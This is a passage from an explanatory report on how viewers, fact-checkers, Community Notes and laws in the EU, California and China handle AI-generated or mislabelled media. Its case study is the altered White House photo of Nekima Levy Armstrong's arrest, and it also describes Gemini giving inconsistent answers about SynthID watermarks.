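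If the owner made the bribe video with a Google tool and left the watermark alone, a viewer could probably get an answer from Gemini within a minute or two, even if the operator blocked downloads. Otherwise the viewer would most likely have to judge by eye. The politician's website might have a denial, but a politician who had taken the bribe would deny it too.

The witness's clip is harder for viewers to check, because none of the tools can confirm from the platform's copy that a video is genuine, and the post would still carry the operator's AI label. A viewer can test that label only if the operator names a mark that outsiders can read, and even then the operator may have been the one who added it.

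A phone with Apple's feature might not have helped either, since a person filming soldiers firing on a crowd is unlikely to switch to a special photo mode. To find out whether the shooting happened, viewers will have to look outside the platform for other recordings, or for a newsroom that has seen the original file.

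## What can fact-checkers and other outsiders establish?

Reporters, fact-checkers and forensic experts can investigate a doubtful post even if the file carries no mark. Besides running the file through a tool, they can telephone people who were there, ask the photographer for the original and spend a whole day on one picture. In January 2026 several of them examined the same altered photo, and some of their checks gave much firmer answers than others.

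### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 22 January federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota, over a protest that had disrupted a church service. At 10.21 a.m. Eastern time, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photo of the arrest on X. Levy Armstrong looked calm, and a blur covered the face of the officer behind her. At 10.54 the White House's X account posted an altered version, in which her mouth was open and tears ran down her cheeks, without disclosing the change. Vice President JD Vance reposted it, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. By the afternoon it had about 2.5 million views, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*.

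In *Fact Check*, published by Lead Stories, Thompson (2026) overlaid the two versions using InVID-WeVerify, a verification plug-in for web browsers. The officer's body, the background and even the blur matched, but Levy Armstrong's face differed. *FACT FOCUS*, an Associated Press article in the San Mateo Daily Journal, noted that the officer's badge and the lights behind the curtain were also in the same places, so these were not two photos taken moments apart. Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley, made his own overlay and also concluded that someone had manipulated the White House's version.

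For *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, The Intercept used image search engines to find where each version of the photo had first appeared. It traced the calm version to Noem's posts and the crying version to the White House's account. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told reporters that he had been at the arrest and that she hadn't cried. The next day Levy Armstrong released a video of the arrest, more than seven minutes long, that her husband had shot. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that it shows agents handcuffing her and leading her to a vehicle, and that she never appears to cry.

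The White House didn't deny the change. Its deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, wrote that "the memes will continue". *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes David Rand, a Cornell professor, who thought this looked like an attempt to pass the picture off as a joke. Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, conceded that people who are always online would recognise a meme at once but their grandparents might not, because the picture looks real.

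### Three answers from Gemini

The Intercept also asked Gemini whether the picture contained Google's SynthID watermark. Its reporters uploaded three files: the one they had saved from X, a cropped and re-encoded copy, and Noem's version. The Intercept published Gemini's answer, which was that Google AI had probably generated or modified the first two files and that Noem's appeared to be the original.

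A few hours later Google told the reporters that it couldn't reproduce the result. When they tried again, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the White House's picture an authentic photograph and described the sobbing woman as stoic. In a third test, less than an hour later, Gemini did cite SynthID and said that Google AI hadn't made the picture. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) notes that outsiders had no easy way to tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third had missed a real watermark. Google never explained the difference. The answers may have varied because a chatbot can answer a question about a watermark without running the decoder, as the second reply suggests.

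The Intercept had to change its headline, but its main finding stood because the evidence from the overlay, the lawyer and the video didn't depend on Google. Farid thought the editor had probably used AI. Nobody outside the White House established which program was used, but that wasn't necessary to show that the picture had been altered.

The reporters hadn't kept the wording of their first question, which made the result harder to investigate. Anyone who uses such a tool as evidence should save the question, the answer and the exact file, and run the check more than once before publishing.

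### What each check can prove

An overlay shows that two pictures come from one photograph and where they differ, but not which one was altered, since an editor could just as easily have removed a woman's tears as added them. The upload times suggested that Noem's version was the original, but someone can post a retouched picture before the untouched one. The husband's video was the best evidence on this point because it came from a second camera that the government didn't control. He and Kushner both had reasons to defend her, so their word alone would have been weaker evidence.

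These checks worked against a powerful poster, but X was only the host. It left Noem's version online, and there is no sign that it interfered with the evidence. A hostile operator could have deleted the earlier post or blocked image search engines from the site. It could also have changed the times, because 10.21 and 10.54 both came from X's own servers. Thompson linked to archived copies of both posts. If an independent archive makes such a copy promptly, the copy has a timestamp that the operator can't change.

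Forensic software is most useful after these other steps, when the investigator knows what to test for. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes newsroom verification as tracing the first post, studying the accounts that spread it, checking any metadata, looking for mismatches between sound, lips and light, and comparing the file with independent sources. A detector score can't replace that work. When *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested three commercial tools on political videos, the most accurate was right 77 per cent of the time, and Hive flagged 66 per cent of the genuine videos as fake. Hive flagged none of the genuine photos in VendorBench-100, so good results on photos don't guarantee equally good results on video.

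For the bribe video, a reporter would first look for footage that the owner might have started from. If the owner changed the lips and voice in an old interview, finding the original would expose the fake. A fully generated video may have no such source. The reporter then has to investigate where the supposed meeting took place, who else was there and where the politician was that day. This can disprove a specific story, so a careful owner would post the video without a date or place.

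The witness's clip is easier to check if the witness will talk to a reporter, who can then get the original file from the phone. The reporter can compare that file with the platform's copy, match the buildings to a map and look for anyone else who filmed the soldiers.

### How often fact-checkers reach a firm answer

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examines 112 articles by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, about content that AI might have made or altered. In only 33 of them did Full Fact state without qualification that AI was involved, and in 13 more it called this almost certain or used similar words. In the rest, it was less sure or didn't assess the question. Yet 94 of the 112 items gave people a substantially false or misleading impression. As with the arrest photo, a fact-checker can often show that something is misleading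 without knowing how it was made.

Visible mistakes, such as a soldier with three hands, were the most common evidence of AI, cited in 68 of the articles, but they are becoming rarer as generators improve. Faked videos of real people are often easy to rebut because fact-checkers can find the genuine video that the forger used. Audio is the hardest to check. Experts often can't reach a definite conclusion, and a recording may be the work of a skilled human impersonator rather than an AI program. An owner who released only a sound recording of the bribe would give fact-checkers much less evidence to examine.

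Full Fact doesn't publish every investigation and may drop inconclusive ones, so its published articles overstate how often its investigations reach a clear answer.

Capacity is a bigger problem than accuracy. Claims involving confirmed or suspected AI made up 24 per cent of Full Fact's checks between January 2025 and March 2026, up from 8 per cent in the equivalent period a year earlier. If the 112 articles on these claims are 24 per cent of the total, Full Fact published about 470 checks in those 15 months, or roughly one a day.

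Demand for authenticity checks is far higher. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) uses a 10 per cent sample of the replies on X that asked Grok questions such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day across X. About 5 per cent of the requests that Grok answered concerned whether a picture or video was authentic. At that rate, X users asked about authenticity some 400 times a day, although some requests were jokes and many concerned the same posts.

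### Confirming that something is real

A fact-checker who examines the witness's clip and finds it genuine may never publish the result. Full Fact doesn't always pursue a check that fails to uncover misinformation. Wack and Warren looked at about 116,000 verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations, and only 8 per cent were "true". Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of "true" verdicts was 1.1 per cent. This makes sense for small teams that choose claims because they look false, but it leaves people who doubt genuine footage with little help.

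Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation that answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, is the exception. About 74 per cent of its verdicts in the collection were "true". A newsroom that answered questions about disputed footage in the same way could help the witness more than one that only looks for fakes.

Politicians sometimes call real pictures fake. In 2024 Trump wrote on Truth Social that Kamala Harris had "A.I.'d" a photo of a rally crowd and that nobody had been there. The claim was easy to disprove because many people at the rally had taken their own pictures. Few people may have filmed the soldiers, so a similar claim about them could be harder to disprove.

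Local journalists and fact-checkers who lack forensic skills can send suspicious recordings to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes them to forensic specialists. In 2023 its experts examined two leaked recordings that a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu had dismissed as fabricated. They judged one authentic and couldn't be sure about the other. Such findings are useful to a reporter, but an operator could quote only the uncertain one.

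### Archives and auditors

Posts can disappear within months. When Wack and Warren looked in August for posts that users had questioned in January and February, 11.5 per cent had been deleted, made private or removed. An investigator should therefore save the post, its caption and the media file before contacting the account or the platform. If investigators suspect the operator, two people should save copies from different accounts.

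Auditors who upload test files or sample many posts can show whether the operator treats the witness's posts differently from other people's, but not whether the witness's clip is real. They need many posts to do this, and their access to those posts depends partly on the law.

### Publishers that sign their own material

Some organisations are trying to make their own genuine material easier to check. On 6 October 2026 Government Communications, the UK government's communications service, announced a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content. It told the public, journalists and fact-checkers that they could use Adobe's Inspect tool to find out who made a file, whether it had been edited, and whether it came from an official channel. The trial was due to run for a few weeks. It should help a reporter who has a file from the government's own website, but it will help less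 with a copy from social media, where the credential is usually missing. Inspect also failed to report Nikon's revoked certificate.

IPTC confirms the identity of news publishers and adds the certificates they sign with to its Verified News Publishers List, so a validator can connect a signed file to a known newsroom. Being listed doesn't certify a publisher's journalism.

Broadcasters can lose their own credentials before any platform touches the file, because specialist news-editing programs mostly don't support C2PA yet. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, reports on an October summit in Tokyo. Kodera argues that people expected C2PA to expose fakes, but the practical problem has become how to sign what is real, and uses the wartime experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster as an example. The article advises broadcasters to sign at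 the moment of filming, use the organisation's own identity, check what the content management system keeps, require C2PA support when buying equipment, and measure how many credentials survive production.

These signatures cover only what the publisher signed. If the bribe video had a broadcaster's logo, the broadcaster could deny making it, and the lack of a signature would support the denial. The owner can avoid that by presenting the video as an anonymous leak.

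A publisher can also sign something false. If the White House had signed the crying picture, a validator would have correctly confirmed that it came from the White House. Farid worried that people would ask why they should believe the government's other pictures, such as those of Venezuelan drug boats. A signature can't restore that trust, because it only identifies who is responsible for a picture.

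### Community Notes

A finding still has to reach the people who saw the post. On X the main route is Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This rule makes it hard for one political side to push through its own notes, but it can also block an accurate note on a divisive subject.

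The White House's post shows how volunteers can bring an outside fact check onto X. By 2.42 p.m. that day, less than four hours after the post appeared, contributors were already rating a note that quoted Thompson's fact check. *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2026), an entry in the Birdwatch Archive, which republishes X's data, records one contributor marking the note unhelpful and saying the post didn't need one. The next day PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) reported that X was displaying a note that called the picture "digitally altered".

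According to Chrysidis and colleagues, about 11.5 per cent of proposed notes are published, and the most active tenth of contributors write about 58 per cent of notes. AI programs now write many notes too. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) explains that human contributors still decide which notes X displays, so more writers won't help much unless enough people rate the notes.

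Wack and Warren measured what happened to 29,294 posts that at least one user had asked Grok to check:

| Subject | Posts with any note | Posts with a displayed note |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 20.2% | 2.7% |
| War and geopolitics | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| Technology and AI | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| All subjects | 15.6% | 3.3% |

Posts about politics were among the most likely to attract a note, but only about one in seven of the political posts with a proposed note had one on display, compared with one in three for technology. A likely reason is that opponents must agree on a note before it is shown, and this would apply strongly to a video of a politician taking a bribe.

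In the first days of the Iran war, Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026, *Briefing*) looked for notes on X about misleading or unlabelled AI pictures and videos of the conflict. They found 11 posts with a displayed note, which had over 36 million views in total, and at least 38 posts, with 47 million views, whose proposed notes hadn't received enough ratings to be displayed. Fact-checking websites were a source for 21 of the 49 notes, so a platform that relies on volunteers still needs professional fact-checkers.

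Notes also arrive late. In Wack and Warren's data, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites studies showing that notes have historically become visible after about 80 per cent of a post's engagement. In internal tests during the pilot, cited by Chrysidis and colleagues, people who saw a note were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost the tweet. If both figures still hold, a typical displayed note prevents only about 5 to 7 per cent of the likes and reposts a post would otherwise receive.

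### What the operator can do to a note

X runs Community Notes, so a hostile operator could weaken it in many ways, such as raising the rating threshold or delaying the calculation. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) lists less noticeable choices, such as where on the screen a note appears and whether copies of the post carry it. If a note appeared on the original but not on copies, the owner could spread the bribe video through friendly accounts without the correction.

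X's openness limits this to some extent. X publishes the scoring program and the data on notes and ratings, so researchers can look for a rule that favours somebody. Wack and Warren did so and found a filter with serious consequences for the witness. Contributors can write notes confirming that a post is not misleading, but the program never gives these notes the status they need for display. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the study, and X displayed none, although raters marked them helpful more often than notes that flagged a post as misleading (60.6 per cent of ratings against 50.0).

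X's documentation describes the filter and a plan to change it. X stopped giving these notes any status in March 2022, after noticing that raters often thought an accurate tweet didn't need one, and later restored only the lesser statuses. The rule was reasonable for tweets nobody doubted, but it works poorly for a genuine clip that the operator has called AI-made, because volunteers can't put a confirmation under it. If the operator claims in a post that the clip is fake, a volunteer could still propose a note on that post. An AI label isn't a post, so nobody can attach a note to it.

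Many users ask Grok instead of waiting for a note, and it replied after a median of 59 seconds. It confirmed 51.4 per cent of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict as true, but only 30 per cent of its answers named a source or gave a link. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 per cent). On a hostile platform, the quickest answer would come from the operator, which has the most reason to mislead users.

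### Corrections outside the platform

Newspapers and broadcasters can publish a correction without the operator's permission. The Associated Press supplied its reports on the arrest photo to other outlets, so people who never open X could read them in Fortune or a local Californian paper. But the crying picture had 2.5 million views within hours, and none of this coverage measured how many of those viewers later learned it was altered. A search for the picture will probably turn up the fact checks, but people who believed it have little reason to search.

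Reporters, election officials, lawyers and staff at other platforms are among those who do look, and they can act on a finding even if the operator buries it. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer who spoke to The Intercept about Levy Armstrong's case, said he would try to use the altered picture as evidence of a political prosecution. Another lawyer, Ron Kuby, doubted that a judge would impose any meaningful sanction over it.

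Wack and Warren cite a survey experiment in four countries in which people were more willing to engage with a correction framed as a confirmation than with one framed as a refutation. A newsroom that has verified the witness's clip would therefore probably reach more readers with the headline "This video is real" than with one about the operator's false label. It should also publish the clip on its own site, so that readers can watch it without the label.

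## Can the law make an operator preserve and show provenance?

A newspaper can publish a correction without the operator's permission, but it can't make the operator keep a manifest or display a label. Lawmakers can try to, and the EU, California and China all have rules on marking AI content. Those rules place very different requirements on the platform that carries it.

### The AI Act and the platform that only hosts

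Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that put generative systems on the market under their own names, to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-made. Deployers, the people and organisations that use such systems professionally, must tell viewers when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake. The grace period for adding marks to the output of generators already on the market in August ended on 2 December, so companies such as Luma, whose files had no machine-readable mark in September, can no longer rely on it.

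A platform that only carries other people's content has neither duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) encourage such platforms to preserve the marks, but a platform that strips them doesn't break the Act. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Regulators will probably follow them anyway.

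An operator that runs its own generator must mark the output. xAI would break this rule if it reserved for Musk a version of Grok that left its output unmarked. The EU's AI Office enforces the rule when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as xAI does. National authorities handle most other cases, and anyone affected can complain to them. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

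Providers must also give people who encounter the content a way to detect the marks. The Commission wants detectors that anyone can run, ideally on their own device, and accepts a company's private checker only until a shared standard exists. Such detectors would help viewers of the bribe video more than any labeling rule, because viewers wouldn't have to guess which company's checker to use and the platform would have no part in the check. The marks must also withstand deliberate attacks, but only as far as current technology allows, and current technology offers little protection against a determined engineer.

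The marking rule exempts standard editing, such as noise reduction and small colour corrections. A company whose tool only smooths a patch of sky in the witness's footage therefore doesn't have to mark the result as AI-made. But the company may still choose to mark it, in which case the trivial-edit trick still works.

In June the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out practical steps for providers and deployers (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), it generally calls for providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking. Companies that don't sign have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate, and they can expect more questions. The Code isn't written for platforms that only host content.

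### An owner who posts fakes

Under the AI Act, the duty to label deepfakes falls on whoever used the AI system. Musk reposted the Harris and Venezuela videos, which other people had made, so he would not have to label either. The clip of kneeling soldiers that Trump's account posted in November would not need a label either, because it was already online in April and the duty doesn't cover deepfakes made before 2 August 2026.

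An owner who makes the fake personally may also be exempt. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and the Commission's examples include deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. The May draft of the guidelines did not extend the exemption to deepfakes made publicly available, according to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, so the final version is looser. Activity counts as professional if it regularly earns the person money. A regulator could argue that an owner posting on the platform he profits from is not acting in a purely personal capacity. The exemption clearly doesn't apply if the owner's employees make the fake on the company's behalf.

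The maker of an evidently satirical deepfake must still disclose the use of AI, but may do it in a way that doesn't spoil the joke. This allowance doesn't cover content whose nature might be unclear to the audience. Whether something is a deepfake doesn't depend on whether its maker intended to deceive. The image of Trump dressed as pope would probably qualify as satire, but the De Niro picture probably wouldn't, since nothing marked it as a joke.

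The Act also applies to deployers outside the EU who post deepfakes on the open internet, and a public authority can be a deployer. In principle, the White House would have to label a picture like the altered arrest photo if it made one today, but a European regulator seems very unlikely to fine it.

### Labelling under the Digital Services Act

The EU's other law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, does regulate platforms. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections and public debate, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against them. One possible step, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to prominently mark realistic generated or manipulated media and give users an easy way to declare it.

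Because labelling is a listed measure rather than a duty, a platform doesn't break the law just by failing to label a deepfake. The Commission would have to show that the platform's efforts against the risk are inadequate as a whole. X could reply that Community Notes work better than labels, and the Commission would need evidence that they don't.

Other EU documents add some pressure. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that platforms label deepfakes and keep the label when users reshare the post. A 2025 code of conduct on disinformation commits its signatories to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues name Instagram, TikTok and YouTube as signatories, but not X, the fourth platform in their audit. They also note that neither the DSA nor its public guidance specifies how a platform should handle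 mislabelling. The witness therefore has little to rely on. The DSA lets users appeal when a platform removes or demotes their posts, but it is unclear whether they could appeal a false AI label alone.

The DSA covers the owner's posts better than the AI Act does. Article 35(1)(k) applies to fakes made with any tool, including Photoshop, by anyone, at any time. Platforms must also enforce their own terms and conditions. If X bans deceptive media but ignores the ban for Musk, the Commission could treat that as a breach, even though no law required X to adopt the ban. The rules on systemic risk don't apply to Truth Social because it has far fewer than 45 million users in the EU.

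### California's rules for 2027

California comes closest to requiring what C2PA's designers hoped platforms would do voluntarily. The California AI Transparency Act originally covered only AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, those whose systems have more than a million monthly users have had to put hidden marks in their output and offer a free detection tool. In 2025, AB 853 added duties for platforms, and AB 2713, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, revised them. The platform duties start on 1 January 2027.

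They cover social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and search services with more than 2 million monthly users, a threshold that Truth Social may well meet. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which a platform must:

- detect provenance data in the content it distributes;
- reliably show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-made or captured by a camera, and name the system or device;
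- let users inspect the data;
- not knowingly strip the data or a digital signature from uploads, posts or downloads, "to the extent technically feasible".

The rules make no exception for posts by the platform's owner, for parody or for personal use, because the platform only passes on what the file already contains. An honest operator that followed them would prevent most of the losses in the upload tests.

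The wording lets a hostile operator argue that preserving a manifest through compression isn't feasible, though TikTok's signed downloads weaken that claim. The word "knowingly" protects a careless operator until somebody tells it what its software is doing. Researchers could therefore send each platform their test results in a dated letter.

An operator can meet the inspection requirement by showing the provenance data in its own app, so viewers may again have to trust the operator's account of it. A platform may offer a download instead, but in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis by the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the Assembly, the state's lower house, explains that copyright owners had feared piracy if viewers could download the content itself. The compromise is reasonable, but a viewer with the record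 and not the original file can't check the hard binding.

Platforms only have to act on provenance data that complies with, or is interoperable with, a widely adopted specification. C2PA manifests should qualify. SynthID, the mark most likely to survive on the bribe video, is less certain to qualify because Google controls the decoder. The ban on stripping applies to platforms, so it would be hard to use against an owner who deleted the manifest before posting.

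The law doesn't directly help the witness. If an operator used a generator to put an AI watermark on the witness's clip, the app would report that watermark accurately, and the revised section doesn't ban adding a false watermark. From 2028, new cameras and phones sold in California must mark their recordings by default, which should give more witnesses a signed original.

AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, a summary in a database of AI laws, lists a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation. The state's attorney general or a city's or county's lawyers would have to sue to collect it. If a court counted each day as one violation, stripping provenance data for a year would cost about $1.8 million, which X could easily afford. If the court counted each stripped file, 10,000 files would cost $50 million.

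### China's labelling measures

China also requires marking. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies in March 2025, took effect on 1 September that year. Platforms that distribute content must check uploaded files for a hidden label in the metadata and put a visible notice on the post if they find one. If the file has no label but the user declares that AI made it, the notice says that the content may be synthetic. If the platform only detects traces of AI, the notice calls the content suspected synthetic. The platform also writes its own details into the file's metadata, much as TikTok does with its signed downloads.

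Ordinary users must declare AI content, even in personal posts. Nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label, and someone who put an AI label on the witness's real footage would seem to break that rule.

The Chinese state writes the rules, enforces them and controls much of the news. If officials wanted a genuine clip of soldiers firing on a crowd to look fake, the witness would have to complain to those officials' colleagues. The rule against forged labels is stricter than anything in the EU or California, but it probably protects witnesses least in cases like this, when they most need it.

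### How the laws fare against each kind of operator

| Law | Platforms covered | What the platform must do | The owner's own posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None that only host content | Nothing, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks | A label only on deepfakes the owner made professionally |
| EU Digital Services Act | More than 45 million monthly EU users | Reduce systemic risks, with labelling as one option | Covered like any other post |
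| California, from January 2027 | More than 2 million monthly users | Detect, show and not knowingly strip standard marks | Covered like any other post |
| China | Services that distribute content | Check for marks and add a visible notice | Covered like any other post |

California's law could help a great deal with careless operators, and with indifferent ones too if the fines are large enough. These two groups probably account for most of the evidence that platforms lose.

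Researchers need data to show that a partisan operator favours its owner. Article 40 of the DSA requires very large platforms to give researchers who study systemic risks access to publicly available data, and lets vetted researchers ask for internal data through a national regulator. With this data, researchers could check whether labels go missing more often on the owner's posts than on similar posts by other people. These rules don't apply to smaller platforms, so researchers can't use them to get data from Truth Social.

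A legal duty to report provenance "reliably" won't stop an operator willing to forge evidence from lying, but the law can make lying harder and riskier. An employee asked to falsify a label would be helping to break the law, and might refuse or keep the emails as evidence. A court can also order a company to hand over its records, which no fact-checker can do.

### Enforcement against X

The Commission has fined X once under the DSA, in December 2025, two years after opening its case. The 120 million euro fine was for misleading paid "verified" ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data. None of this concerned AI labels, but outsiders need access to data to catch a partisan operator. The Commission opened another investigation in January 2026, into Grok's role on X.

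Britain's regulator, Ofcom, also began investigating that month, after the scandal over Grok's undressed images of people. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 18 million pounds or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order British internet providers to block the site.

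Ofcom had issued no provisional decision by its update of 14 October, nine months into the case. It had discovered that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X without proving that their users were adults, and X fixed this when told. Ofcom then dropped that part of the inquiry, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

The case also shows how the ownership of a generator can limit an inquiry. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the inquiry doesn't include xAI, because the Act limits Ofcom's power to investigate images made by standalone chatbots. Ofcom can examine how X handled the spread of the images, but the law treats X and xAI separately even though Musk controls both.

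Ofcom's most useful contribution to the provenance problem may be its audit method. In February it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok, in which its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). A regulator could test for false or missing AI labels in the same way, and an operator would find it hard to treat the regulator's accounts differently if it didn't know which ones they were. But the Online Safety Act concerns illegal content, and neither an unlabelled political fake nor a false AI label on real footage would obviously count as illegal.

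### When the operator has friends in government

*U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the Ofcom case became a quarrel over censorship. Musk called the British government "fascist" and accused ministers of wanting "any excuse for censorship". The Trump administration had already barred five Europeans from the United States for allegedly pressing technology firms to censor Americans, and the State Department had told some embassies in Europe to lobby against parts of the DSA. A regulator that fines X therefore risks a dispute with Washington.

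Regulators can still act. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked X over the Grok images, and the Commission's fine came during the same dispute. The DSA puts the Commission in charge of supervising the largest platforms, which helps if an operator is close to one EU country's government. In the United States, the president's company owns Truth Social, and a federal agency whose head the president can dismiss is unlikely to fine it. California's officials don't answer to the president, so they are better placed to act, if the courts let them.

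### Free speech

American courts have blocked two related California laws from 2024, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. One required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes, and the other banned people from distributing some deceptive election material. The man who made the Harris parody was among those who sued, and X also challenged the rules for platforms.

The provenance rules for 2027 require a platform to pass on what a camera or generator recorded about a file. They require neither removal nor a judgement about truth, so they don't give officials the powers critics fear, such as deciding which political jokes are lies or ordering a video removed before an election to favour one side. An operator could still argue that the state is forcing it to publish statements it doesn't want to make, and a court might agree. The argument seems weaker here because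 the statements are factual and come from somebody else.

European regulators give a similar reply. The Commission's guidelines state that an AI label should not affect whether a platform treats the content as illegal, and Ofcom says its job is to judge whether platforms have taken appropriate steps against illegal content and content harmful to children. Neither reply addresses incorrect labels. If the law rewards platforms for labelling more, they will probably mislabel more genuine footage.

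Young and colleagues advise governments to raise their demands only as fast as the technology improves. This makes sense for rules about detection, where a strict mandate could lead platforms to use unreliable tools. But it is a poor reason to delay a ban on stripping manifests, which platforms already know how to keep.

### Anonymous sources

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Besides the case of the filmmaker whose software attached her name without her noticing, Masnick passes on three larger worries from WITNESS. Without any change to C2PA's specification, a government could require journalists to register their identities before their work can carry valid credentials. Someone could combine many records that look harmless on their own, such as times, places and device numbers, to trace an activist photographer's movements over several months. People who check a file may also leave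 a record of what they looked at.

The laws do contain some protection for personal information. The Commission's guidelines say that companies should not process information about a file's creator to mark or detect AI content, and should delete other personal data once detection is finished. Providers don't have to record a file's full history. California's definition of "system provenance data" excludes anything that could reasonably be tied to a particular user, and platforms don't have to keep or display personal information. WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules and helped with the EU's Code of Practice.

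These protections limit what the law demands, but no law required the default setting in the filmmaker's software that added her name. They also offer little defence against the government WITNESS has in mind, which would write its own law. Lawmakers could at least require cameras and editing programs to leave identity out unless the user chooses to add it. For someone filming soldiers, that setting could matter more than whether the platform keeps the record.
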